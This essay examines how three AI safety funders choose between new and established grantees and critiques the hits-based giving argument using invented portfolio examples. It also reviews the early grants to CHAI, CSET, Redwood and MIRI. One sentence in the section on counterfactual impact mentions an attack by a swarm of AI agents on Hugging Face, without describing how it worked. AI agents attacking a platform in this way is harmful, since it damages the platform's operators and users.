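# How AI safety funders have publicly reasoned about backing new organizations

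## The funders and the choice between new and existing grantees

Philanthropists pay for much of the work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. A funder can renew an existing grantee's funding, pay for a new team inside that group, or back a new organization. The funder knows far more about an existing grantee, whose staff, accounts and finished work it can inspect, than about a founding team, which has only a plan and its members' past work to show.

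Three funders have publicly explained, at quite different lengths, how they choose between new and existing grantees. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many to individuals, until it closed in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors.

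A new organization is one that has no operating record when a funder makes the grant, including a founding team that has not yet incorporated. The term excludes older institutions applying to a funder for the first time, so a name that is new to a list of grants may belong to a group that is ten years old and not a new organization.

A renewal is a further grant to a grantee whose earlier money is running out. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund renewed its support for Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, with a grant of $121,575. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 that the fund had been his first significant funder and had been happy with his progress since. Renewal is not automatic at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which requires past grantees to submit a new application each time and warns them that different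 advisers, with different opinions, will probably read it.

General support is money for an organization as a whole rather than for a particular project. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charity status of its own, so founders can take charitable money before they have set up a charity. Miles's grant went through a sponsor, Ashgro, as did $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small group that maintains websites for people entering the field. Sponsorship also makes it harder to tell from the label "general support" whether a grant went to a new organization or to a new team within an existing one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table uses the label for whole institutions, but also for a single laboratory at Cornell University and for AI Impacts, a project whose money goes to the Machine Intelligence Research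 Institute.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Funders often claim it but can seldom demonstrate it. In September 2026, Smith (2026) asked Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether AI safety infrastructure like Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood, a research group that OpenAI brought in to analyze the July attack by a swarm of AI agents on the developer platform Hugging Face. Berger answered that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He may well be right, but his claim is about philanthropy as a whole. The counterfactual impact of one funder's money also depends on whether another donor would have stepped in, which his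 answer does not address.

### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. The foundation has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so it relies on Coefficient Giving to find and assess grants. Berger sets Coefficient Giving's direction and oversees its grantmaking.

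When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. Smith reported in September 2026 that the organization was on track to give $2 billion that year and had given $7 billion in all. The two totals are hard to reconcile, since ten months at that pace would not add $3 billion, and they may count from different years. All the figures also include global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, so none of them measures its spending on AI safety.

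The renaming marked a change in whose money the organization directs. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025. Its former focus areas became funds that outside donors can support individually. Most of the AI work is now in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. That fund also took over part of an older program for building up the fields that deal with global catastrophic risks, and a second fund took over the rest. The program's staff and work stayed the same. In a forum post on the day of the announcement, Coefficient Giving conceded that donors who pick single funds may move the overall allocation away from what its own staff would consider best, and said that it was comfortable with this.

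The same post presented the grantmaking strategy as unchanged, which is some reason to think that Open Philanthropy's earlier writing, including its essay on hits-based giving, still describes the organization. But Berger's letter mentions an almost entirely new leadership team in 2025. Many of the people who now approve grants to new organizations did not write its published reasons for making them.

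### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, averaging about $43,000. From 2017 until it closed about nine years later, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking group it belonged to. Coefficient Giving gave more than that in a single grant, a $36 million renewal for Redwood Research in November 2025.

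The Long-Term Future Fund raised money from donors of many sizes and was sometimes short of it. Zhang and colleagues describe a funding bar (the quality that a proposal had to reach) that rose at the end of 2022 as money for the field shrank, rose again when the fund ran short of cash, and peaked around September 2023. The outcome of an application could therefore depend on the month in which it was considered. The three funders were also partly connected. Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the first half of 2021. From August 2023, the fund deliberately distanced itself from Open Philanthropy to give the field a wider range of perspectives and grantees more independence.

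A handful of fund managers, most of them part-time, made the Long-Term Future Fund's decisions. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that it meant to rely on people who spent most of their working time doing what the grantees wanted to do, such as running organizations or technical research, and a minority of it judging applications. When the managers stepped back, they closed the fund, reasoning that donors had trusted them in particular, and EA Funds opened a separate Transformative AI Fund under a new team.

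Only some of the 820 grants are relevant to new organizations. The fund paid $40,680 toward a master's student's tuition at Stanford and $1,500 for the computing costs of one research paper. Recipients of such grants may found organizations years later, but the fund approved the grants as bets on a person or a piece of research. EA Funds says that for many organizations, projects and people, their first check came from the fund, but it does not give separate figures for each group.

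### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". Its main role is to collect applications, organize their assessment and recommend grants, which donors then pay. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, traces Tallinn's fortune to Skype, where he was a founding engineer, to cryptocurrency, and to early investments in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Shapira, who was one of the fund's advisers in 2026, counts Tallinn among Anthropic's largest shareholders.

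Tallinn has been the main donor throughout. The grant table also lists the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as a donor for 2020 and 2021, and Moskovitz for 2026. Moskovitz's money now reaches AI safety groups through two of the three funders, so those two are less independent of each other than they appear.

Authority is more dispersed at the Survival and Flourishing Fund than at the other two funders. Advisers called Recommenders state how valuable further money to each applicant would be, and a procedure called the S-process combines their judgments into proposed grants. Other advisers, called Speculators, can approve quick early grants. Tallinn publishes his priorities, which guide the advisers without binding them. The donors decide how much weight each Recommender gets, and in at least one round, the second of 2023, the donors could also adjust the final amounts. Since 2024, an Initiative Committee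 has made some grants without an application.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals that rose from about $5 million for 2020 to $42 million for 2023 (including $9.62 million from a separate program called Lightspeed Grants), then fell to $24 million for 2024. The 2025 round came to $34.92 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The announced rounds from the last quarter of 2019 to 2025 total about $146 million. The 2026 Main Round added $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its advance estimate, bringing the sum to about $210 million. Most of the recent money has gone to AI, which accounts for about $29 million of the $34.33 million in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund now makes some of its recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only if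 the recipient raises money elsewhere.

The overshoot is mildly encouraging for new applicants, because if the total can increase, a grant to a founding team need not reduce an older group's grant. It is impossible to tell from the announcement whether the total increased in 2026 because of the quality of the applications or because a second large donor arrived.

### What the funders publish, and what they leave out

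These funders have explained their reasoning in several kinds of sources. Coefficient Giving has pages on the grants it makes public, and its calls for proposals describe the work it wants to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund published payout reports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announces its rounds and lists its grants in a single table. Staff of all three have also discussed their reasoning in essays, interviews and forum comments, where they often speak only for themselves. For example, after several Long-Term Future Fund managers answered a forum question about whether the fund's work had done net harm, Zhang said that these managers did not necessarily represent the fund and guessed that they were more pessimistic than its median member.

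The payout reports come closest to showing how a decision was made. Zhang and colleagues record that one manager strongly supported the grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, while two others who had studied it closely thought it fell short of the bar for funding. The critics worried that the group was taking on too many projects and that weak websites might put newcomers off the field. The managers voted, and the grant passed. Few funders publish this much about disagreements over grants they made.

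Even so, the same report has large gaps. Twenty-five grantees, who received a total of $790,251, asked the fund to anonymize their entries. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked for no public report at all. Zhang doubted that every request for anonymity had a strong reason behind it, and suspected that some grantees just found it annoying to have a public funding source. The fund described seven of the disclosed grants at length. It gave each of the others one line in a table, usually written by the applicant, so these lines describe the proposed work rather than the fund's reasons for supporting it. Zhang wrote all seven longer accounts, including those of grants that other managers had investigated, and those managers reviewed the text afterwards. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports for the successor fund, again with write-ups of selected grants.

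The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes more names and amounts but fewer reasons. Its table lists each grant's donor, recipient, amount, the charity that receives the money, and a purpose, which is nearly always a variant of "general support". The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve Recommenders. The other three chose to stay anonymous, and Speculators may do the same. Unusually, the fund also lists further grants that its advisers would have recommended if Tallinn had provided more money.

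Neither that table nor the Long-Term Future Fund's has a column showing when each grantee began work. To calculate what share of the money went to new organizations, a reader would have to find that date for every recipient, which is impossible for the anonymous ones.

Rejected applicants are even harder to see. The Long-Term Future Fund once published a set of hypothetical grants that it would have narrowly rejected, and Zhang wrote separately about proposals that looked good at first but that the fund declined, often because of surprising private information. Funders have decent reasons not to name rejected applicants, but this skews the evidence, because a founding team that never gets its first grant may leave no trace, while an established group that loses one usually remains visible. Interviews have the same bias. When Berger told Smith that the early bets on AI safety "have aged really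 well", he was talking about groups that had survived long enough for a journalist to ask about them.

Finally, the published reason for a grant may not be the one that decided it. In the closing announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund, its lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote that some of the grants he found most exciting had created legal or reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time he had begun to consider only grants that the charity could comfortably handle. A founder turned down because of that limit would have received a refusal without the reason, and the payout reports would not have shown donors that the limit existed. In a smaller example, the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for the second round of 2023 includes a grant that Tallinn made to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own, beyond the amounts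 that the S-process had recommended.

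## Hits-based giving and the case for unproven organizations

Open Philanthropy's willingness to back unproven groups rests on an argument in *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay by its co-founder and later chief executive. The essay suggested that philanthropy may be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for most of the impact and make up for many failures. A funder who believes this should accept that most of its grants will fail. The idea is still current. Coefficient Giving's December 2025 newsletter, signed by Klemin, lists hits-based giving among the concepts essential to its grantmaking, and EA Funds restated the idea in 2026 for the Transformative AI Fund.

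Karnofsky was writing about risk in general, across causes as different as criminal justice and farm animal welfare, and he hardly discussed whether a grantee should be new. A founding team is an obvious example of a risky grantee, but an old institution can take risks too, so his argument alone is not enough to make the case for new organizations.

### The argument of the 2016 essay

Karnofsky begins with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. His Open Philanthropy essay compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, he regards the two as equally promising. A funder who follows this reasoning would choose the riskier grant if it had the same chance of preventing 5,100 deaths.

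Expected value does not favor grants for being risky, so Karnofsky needed separate reasons to think the best opportunities are usually risky. His main evidence was the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession without being able to predict whether they would succeed, and according to the scholar Steven Teles, they changed it profoundly. Karnofsky reasoned that one such success could make up for many failures.

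All of these examples are successes. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that survivorship bias might have affected them, but replied that he had not drawn them from a huge space of possibilities, because even before their famous gifts these donors would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. This helps a little, but we still don't know how many failed grants those donors made, or how many equally prominent donors achieved nothing. He was franker in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), an interview published for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, where he called the case studies "cherry-picked" and explained that he had started from a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes. The essay also acknowledges that the examples show how large an effect was rather than whether it was good,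 and not everyone is pleased with what the conservative donors achieved.

In June 2017, an audience member asked Karnofsky whether hits-based giving had historically done better than giving based on measurable results. According to the transcript published by GiveWell (2017), he said he did not know and doubted that anyone could work out the return: "It's too hard to find all the things that didn't work." He thought the known hits made the approach worth trying, partly to find out how well it works. That is a reasonable case for an experiment, but it is a weaker claim than saying that risky grants do more good.

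Karnofsky's other arguments are more theoretical. Philanthropists usually have less money than governments or investors, but they do not need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. They can therefore pay for ideas that are unproven, decades from having any effect, or hard for outsiders to appreciate, and he concluded that funding long shots is what they do best. He also compared philanthropy with venture capital, in which a few investments produce most of the profit, citing the investor Paul Graham's 2012 essay *Black Swan Farming*. He thought a hits-based approach was even more likely to suit philanthropists than investors, because philanthropists have more freedom.

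The comparison with venture capital has two weaknesses. A failed charitable project can leave its field worse off than before, whereas an investor in a failed company loses only the investment. Donors also never get a market price that shows what a project was worth, as investors eventually do when a company is sold or fails to find a buyer.

Karnofsky then asks which ordinary rules of good grantmaking would have ruled out the great hits, and rejects those rules. A new organization would break several of them. He does not require strong evidence in advance, because gathering evidence takes money and sustained effort, so a well-evidenced idea has usually had other funders already. He does not require a high probability of success either, since showing one would usually take the same evidence. He wants to know what experts think, and would worry if no experienced person agreed with him, but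 he is willing to side with some experts against others. He is also willing to make grants that are controversial or that look overconfident and underinformed.

He also rejects the idea that a funder should be able to justify every grant fully in writing. He fears that staff who think ahead to the public explanation will avoid grants that are hard to explain. Open Philanthropy therefore separated arguing for a grant from explaining it publicly. Staff argued for the grant in an internal document, and after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other staff adapted the document for publication. This probably did protect unusual grants, but it also means that the published reasons were never meant to be the whole case.

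Karnofsky still wanted staff to ask whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable (open to progress). He wanted them to consider the best plausible case, in which a project achieves all its long-term goals, and the worst, in which it is misguided and does damage. He expected them to know the field deeply or trust somebody who does. He also advised them to hesitate over a project that suits another funder, since that funder may be about to pay for it or may have turned it down for good reasons. He preferred to have few people making decisions, and to fund strong leaders with few or no conditions. He distinguished boldness from arrogance, arguing that a funder can back an unpopular idea while admitting doubt, studying the objections, and refusing to deceive or coerce anyone.

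### What the argument needs before it favors a new group

The argument for hits-based giving does not depend on the grantee being a new organization. According to Wiblin and Harris, the scientist Gregory Pincus already had a research team when McCormick began funding him. Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy essay describes an ideal grant as one that supports "the work of person Y", somebody with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. That person could be starting an organization or could just as well be a university professor.

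The case for funding new organizations can depend on small differences in their estimated chance of success. In an invented example, a funder can give $1 million to each of twenty new groups, each with a 5% chance of producing a result worth $40 million and otherwise producing nothing. The expected return is $2 per dollar, compared with a reliable $1.50 from an existing grantee. If the new groups' true chance is only 3%, their expected return falls to $1.20 per dollar, and the funder should have chosen the existing grantee.

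| Chance of a hit per group | Expected return per dollar | Chance that all twenty fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 36% |
| 3.75% (break-even) | 1.5 | 47% |
| 3% | 1.2 | 54% |

A good policy and a bad one differ by two percentage points in their chance of a hit, and a funder can hardly tell them apart from the results of one portfolio. If the funder initially considers 5% and 3% equally likely, it should be about 40% confident in the higher figure after twenty failures. A single hit is even less informative, because the probability of exactly one hit is 38% at the higher chance and 34% at the lower. Yet one hit would bring in $40 million on a budget of $20 million, and everyone involved would feel vindicated. To tell the two chances apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction, the funder would need results from about a thousand such grants, more than the Long-Term Future Fund made in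 its whole existence.

Now suppose the existing grantee wants $1 million for a long shot of its own, with the same 5% chance of the same $40 million. That project's expected return is also $2 per dollar, so the hits-based argument gives no reason to prefer the new groups. They may even be worse bets, because they have setup costs. If a new group spends a fifth of its grant on setup, and its chance of a hit is proportional to what is left for the work, that work has to be 25% more promising than the established group's to match its expected return.

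A new organization therefore needs some other advantage. It may do work that no existing group can or will do, which is most plausible in a young field. But even a young field doesn't always need new organizations. In the transcript from GiveWell, Karnofsky describes a chicken-and-egg problem in AI safety, in which senior researchers already had other interests and junior researchers were wary of a field without senior ones. Open Philanthropy responded at the time by funding whatever senior researchers it could and planning a fellowship for junior ones, neither of which required a new institution.

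A new organization may also have an advantage if the established group already has money for its best ideas, because the group's next dollar then does less good than its average dollar. The right comparison for a grant to the new organization is with that next dollar. Karnofsky's interest in neglected work may favor founders, who often have no other funder, but his warning about projects that others have declined for good reasons applies to them too.

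Karnofsky also preferred a world in which individuals pursue what excites them, and the better ideas gain support as they prove their value, to one in which everyone has to agree beforehand. This is the closest his essay comes to an argument for founders. A founder with a strange idea has to persuade a funder, but doesn't need a manager's approval as an employee would. The argument is much weaker if the manager would have approved the idea.

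The advantage most specific to new groups is what a funder can learn from a first grant. If the funder in the example gives each group $250,000 at first and pays the other $750,000 only to the ten that look best after a year, it spends $12.5 million instead of $20 million. On the generous assumption that those ten include all the eventual hits, the return rises to 3.2 per dollar at a 5% chance of a hit and to 1.9 at 3%, so even the weaker portfolio beats the reliable grantee. If the funder's choice after a year is no better than chance, it can expect to lose half the hits, and the return at a 5% chance falls from 2 to 1.6. Funders can also pay for an established group's project in stages, but they usually have less left to learn about that group.

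### Whose judgment to trust

When evidence cannot show whether a grant is good, someone has to judge. Karnofsky (2016) acknowledged in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that hits-based philanthropy depends on many judgment calls. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders and of program officers, who each lead the grantmaking in one cause. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) used a hypothetical grant for research into new malaria treatments to explain whose judgment he thought a donor should rely on.

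In a project-based approach, a program officer finds the research and explains it to the donor, who decides whether it is likely to work. But the donor knows less than the program officer, who knows less than the researchers, so program officers may recommend whatever is easiest to justify.

In a people-based approach, the donor chooses a program officer carefully and then defers to that person, without needing to know the details of the research. The people who know the most lead the decisions, and Karnofsky considered this ideal for hits-based giving. But it depends on choosing the right people, and the only good way he knew to evaluate someone was to work with them for a long time. He also warned that people trusted this much might base decisions on relationships rather than merit. A donor who just looks for impressive people will tend to find those who have already succeeded, often in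 fields that are already popular.

A process-based approach relies on fixed criteria and a panel of reviewers, whose ratings the funder combines by a set rule. The US National Institutes of Health often works like this. The approach depends less on any one person's judgment or friendships, but applicants learn to write for the criteria, decisions tend to be slow, and unusual proposals do worse when the funder averages many opinions. Karnofsky acknowledged that experts could design a process specifically to find hits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process is closest to the process-based approach.

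If working with someone is the only good way to judge them, a funder can confidently judge founders it already knows but will struggle with strangers. It will also have worked with its existing grantees for a while. The people-based approach, which Karnofsky thought best for finding hits, may therefore favor established leaders and personal acquaintances over unknown founders, unless the funder finds another way to judge them.

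Open Philanthropy deferred only partly to its program officers. Karnofsky describes an experimental "50/40/10" rule, under which he and Cari Tuna, who approved the grants, wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of a program officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they only had to see how a grant might look exciting to someone with more context. They would defer entirely on the remaining 10%, provided the downside risks were manageable. In the interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said a grant in this last group needed only a very short email and went ahead after 24 hours unless the approvers saw a major red flag. They could use the half they understood to check whether a program officer deserved this freedom.

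### Overestimated long shots

A funder can only estimate a group's chance of success, and the groups it chooses will tend to be those it has overestimated. Suppose, in another invented example, that 200 founding teams apply. Forty have a 5% chance of a hit, the other 160 have a 1% chance, and the funder classifies each team correctly 80% of the time. It will recognize 32 of the strong teams but also mistake 32 of the weak ones for strong. It will believe that each of these 64 teams has a 5% chance, but their average chance is 3%, which is below the break-even point in the earlier example. If the funder were right 90% of the time, the average would be 3.77%, just enough to break even.

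Large potential benefits make this worse, because a small error in a small probability changes the answer. Other funders face the same difficulty. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Strategic Philanthropy and Its Discontents* also recommends weighing potential benefits by their likelihood, but cautions that funders can seldom be confident about how likely success is. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, said that Open Philanthropy's grantmaking relied crucially on uncertain, subjective judgments, including about what grantees could do and what would happen without the grant.

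Karnofsky's main answer is for funders to gain deep knowledge. He warned that funders who act on a superficial understanding will be biased toward projects that better-informed funders have declined for good reasons. This is much the same error, and expertise should reduce it but does not remove it. To correct for the rest, funders should lower every promising estimate toward the usual success rate for groups of that kind. The essay contains no such adjustment, and a funder could hardly calculate one when nobody has counted the failures.

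This also exposes a flaw in how Karnofsky tests grantmaking rules. He rejects any rule that would systematically discourage the biggest hits, but a rule can improve a portfolio even if it excludes some hits. If the funder demanded some early evidence from its 64 teams, such as a prototype or a short trial of the work, it might turn away a quarter of the strong teams and three-quarters of the weak ones. The remaining 24 strong teams and 8 weak ones would have an average chance of 4%, enough to beat the reliable grantee. Karnofsky shows that a funder should not demand proof, but he does not show that it should forgo evidence it can easily get.

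### Projects that do harm

Karnofsky's example of the 5,000 deaths assumes that a failed grant achieves nothing rather than causing harm. If each of the twenty new groups also had a 1.25% chance of doing $40 million worth of damage, their return would fall from 2 per dollar to 1.5, and they would lose their advantage over the reliable grantee.

Karnofsky described precedents for such damage to Wiblin and Harris, citing a study by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser of philanthropists who had tried to build new academic fields. In a couple of cases, which Karnofsky recalled as nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them), promoters seem to have stunted the field. They attracted hype and media coverage without strong connections to the scientific community, and made the subject hard to work on in universities. A new organization in a small field can easily make the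 same mistake, because outsiders may judge the whole field by it.

The essay's direct reply is to look at the worst plausible case, which a funder can use to decide how cautious to be and how hard to look for counterarguments before going ahead. This does not establish how much possible damage is too much, or how to weigh a small chance of great harm against a small chance of great success. The 50/40/10 rule is firmer, since it required even the most discretionary grants to have manageable risks. But 24 hours is little time to find a risk that the program officer missed.

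In 2017, a questioner publicly raised the concern that Open Philanthropy's large grant to OpenAI might contribute to bad outcomes from AI. In the GiveWell transcript, Karnofsky admits to some concerns and says his staff had discussed the decision beforehand with the groups most worried about such risks. He adds that this did not make the decision right.

His preference for fewer decision-makers makes the problem harder. Each additional person who can veto a grant can block a brilliant idea that most people dislike, but can also block a harmful idea that one program officer loves. His rules against deception and coercion exclude some harmful projects, but most founders who do damage are probably honest people who turn out to be wrong, and the rules don't exclude them.

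### Friends and conflicts of interest

In the Open Philanthropy essay, Karnofsky accepts a higher risk of bias from conflicts of interest in return for a better chance of a hit. He wrote that he had become friends, and shared a house, with people interested in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They were also some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If he barred friends from advising him or applying for money, he would lose their ideas, and losing even one could greatly reduce a funder's impact if a few projects account for most of it.

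Instead of a ban, he asked staff to disclose relevant connections to the decision-makers, actively seek opposing views, understand the main issues for themselves, consider how their relationships might be distorting their judgment, and consult colleagues without such ties. These measures are sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether staff followed them. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with, and edited the essay to match.

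The argument shows that a funder should listen to its friends, but not that people should decide on their friends' applications. A program officer could propose a friend's new organization, explain why it is promising, and leave the decision to a colleague who has never met the founder. The funder would still hear the idea, and much of the conflict of interest would be removed. Karnofsky asked unconflicted colleagues for their opinion but did not let them decide. He might have replied that only the person closest to the field can recognize the idea's value, and sometimes that will be true. But the conflict matters more for new organizations, because they have no finished work that colleagues can use to check a friend's enthusiasm.

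Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that personal ties are valuable because people share the most useful information about a field, such as who is good at their work, only with those they trust. Nearly everyone who advises a funder may want its money one day, so program officers need relationships close enough for people to tell them the truth. When Wiblin asked whether such closeness conflicted with judging the same people's performance, Karnofsky called it "a huge tension" and said he wished he had more to say about what to do.

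Friends also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten people recommend a founder but formed their views in the same conversations, the funder has far fewer than ten independent opinions. GiveWell made a similar point on its blog, where it said that many flawed studies are useful together if their flaws are mostly unrelated, but not if they share the same bias. Open Philanthropy's hiring may have added to the problem. Karnofsky said in 2017 that he looked for program officers who seemed like better-informed versions of himself and Tuna. Such officers are easier to delegate to, but less likely to notice what he and Tuna have missed.

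Suppose the twenty new groups all depend on one assumption, which has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each group has a 10% chance of a hit, and if it is wrong, none of them has any. The average chance is still 5% and the expected return is still 2 per dollar, but the chance that all twenty fail rises from 36% to 56%. A risk-neutral funder can accept that, but it cannot accept overestimating the chance that the assumption is right, and a circle of like-minded friends is badly placed to correct that error. Karnofsky addresses this problem directly by calling for alternative viewpoints, but he does not specify in the essay how much disagreement should stop a grant.

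### Failure as an excuse

A funder that expects nine in ten grants to fail can treat every failure as part of the plan. Karnofsky often described the approach as nine failures and one hit, but that is only the average. Ten grants with a 10% chance of success each will produce no hits about 35% of the time, so ten failures would be only weak evidence against the approach. A funder with poor judgment could therefore continue for many years without anyone being able to prove that its judgment was poor.

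The essay offers no way to count hits and compare them with what the funder predicted. In December 2016, eight months after it appeared, Wildeford proposed a study to measure this and offered $1,500 to have it done (*How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, 2016). In June 2017, Karnofsky remarked that nobody could find all the failures, which suggests why such a study would be difficult for philanthropy as a whole. That is a much weaker reason for a single funder not to do one, because it has a list of its own grants.

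Open Philanthropy has a better answer in its forecasts than in the essay. In early 2016 it began recording numerical probabilities for events connected with its decisions, so that it could check them later (*Internal Forecasts*). Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, gives the example of a staff member who is 70% confident that a grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. If such predictions come true about 70% of the time, the funder has some reason to trust its staff's judgment. This can especially help with new organizations, because staff can predict whether a founding team will hire a researcher or publish its first results, and check those predictions long before anyone knows whether the group will be a hit.

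The review for Open Philanthropy warns that this check is limited because the people who made the predictions usually score them too, and because the scored predictions are not a random sample. More seriously, a team can meet all its early milestones and never achieve anything important. Karnofsky said in 2017 that staff could predict how many people would be working on AI safety and how many good papers would appear, but that these were only intermediate measures. The final results may take decades, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that little could be learned from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. Forecasts can therefore show that a funder is good at predicting what its grantees will do next year, but not that the chance of a hit was 5% rather than 3%.

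Berger has qualified the theory slightly with experience. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in November 2025 that he had first expected the most cost-effective grants to be either very safe or very risky, but had come to think that a funder can achieve high impact at any level of risk. If he is right, funders should not favor a new organization just because it is unlikely to succeed. His evidence for his own organization's success is harder to assess. In his letter about 2025, Berger admitted that he had struggled for years to describe its track record crisply, and said that staff had written a short summary of its biggest wins for the change of name. Readers cannot calculate a success rate from that summary because it covers only wins.

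## What Open Philanthropy wrote about the organizations it helped to start

Between 2016 and 2021, Open Philanthropy made large early grants to four organizations that became prominent in AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers. Redwood Research works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, had already existed since 2015 when it received its grant in 2017.

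Open Philanthropy published a page about each grant. It also published an unusually frank page about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was founded in 2000 and does mathematical research on AI safety. MIRI is a useful comparison because Open Philanthropy could examine years of its work before deciding on a grant.

| Grantee | Year | Amount | Term | Average per year | Section on risks or reservations | Numerical forecast |
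|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 2016 | $5.56 million | 5 years | $1.1 million | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million | No | No |
| CSET | 2019 | $55 million | 5 years | $11 million | Yes | No |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | $9.42 million | Not stated | Unknown | No | No |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million | Yes | No |

The length of Open Philanthropy's explanations has little to do with the size of its grants. The page for Redwood is three sentences long, while the page for MIRI, which received about a twentieth as much, is much longer. Staff of each grantee also reviewed the text before publication, which may have made it less critical.

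### Gaps in the field and people to fill them

Open Philanthropy justified both university centers by pointing to something the field lacked. In 2016, it expected CHAI to make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and to give people already committed to the subject more time for it. It also expected a well-funded center at a major university to help establish AI safety as a normal part of machine learning.

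Open Philanthropy found some support for this in the history of philanthropy, where donors who succeeded in building new fields had very often paid for new academic centers. It had not finished studying that history, and the pattern may reflect the same survivorship bias as Karnofsky's examples of great hits.

In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy argued that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and may encourage arms races. It thought good advice could correct this, and that the grant to CSET was the best chance it would have for some time to provide that advice.

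Open Philanthropy credited this view of officials to *Technology Roulette*, a report that the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for an existing think tank, the Center for a New American Security. So at least one established institution had already published the argument, and Open Philanthropy had funded outreach about the report. There may have been good reasons to start a new center instead of enlarging an old one, such as the need for a bigger technical staff, but Open Philanthropy did not give them.

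Open Philanthropy gave at least as much weight to who would lead an organization as to the gap it would fill. CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it worried about most. Seven other professors, at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, were to work with him.

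CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had directed the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy talked to several leaders in defense, intelligence and policy about him, and described these conversations as effectively reference checks. His founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, and Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy.

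A funder can thus have a good deal of evidence about the people starting a new institution, but a distinguished career inside established institutions does not show that somebody can build one. Matheny had at least co-founded a charity, New Harvest. A funder considering a team of unknown thirty-year-olds would have no such textbook or references to rely on.

Open Philanthropy argued only on its Berkeley page that a university would lend credibility to the work. It attributed CSET's credibility to Matheny and his colleagues, and gave no reason for choosing Georgetown.

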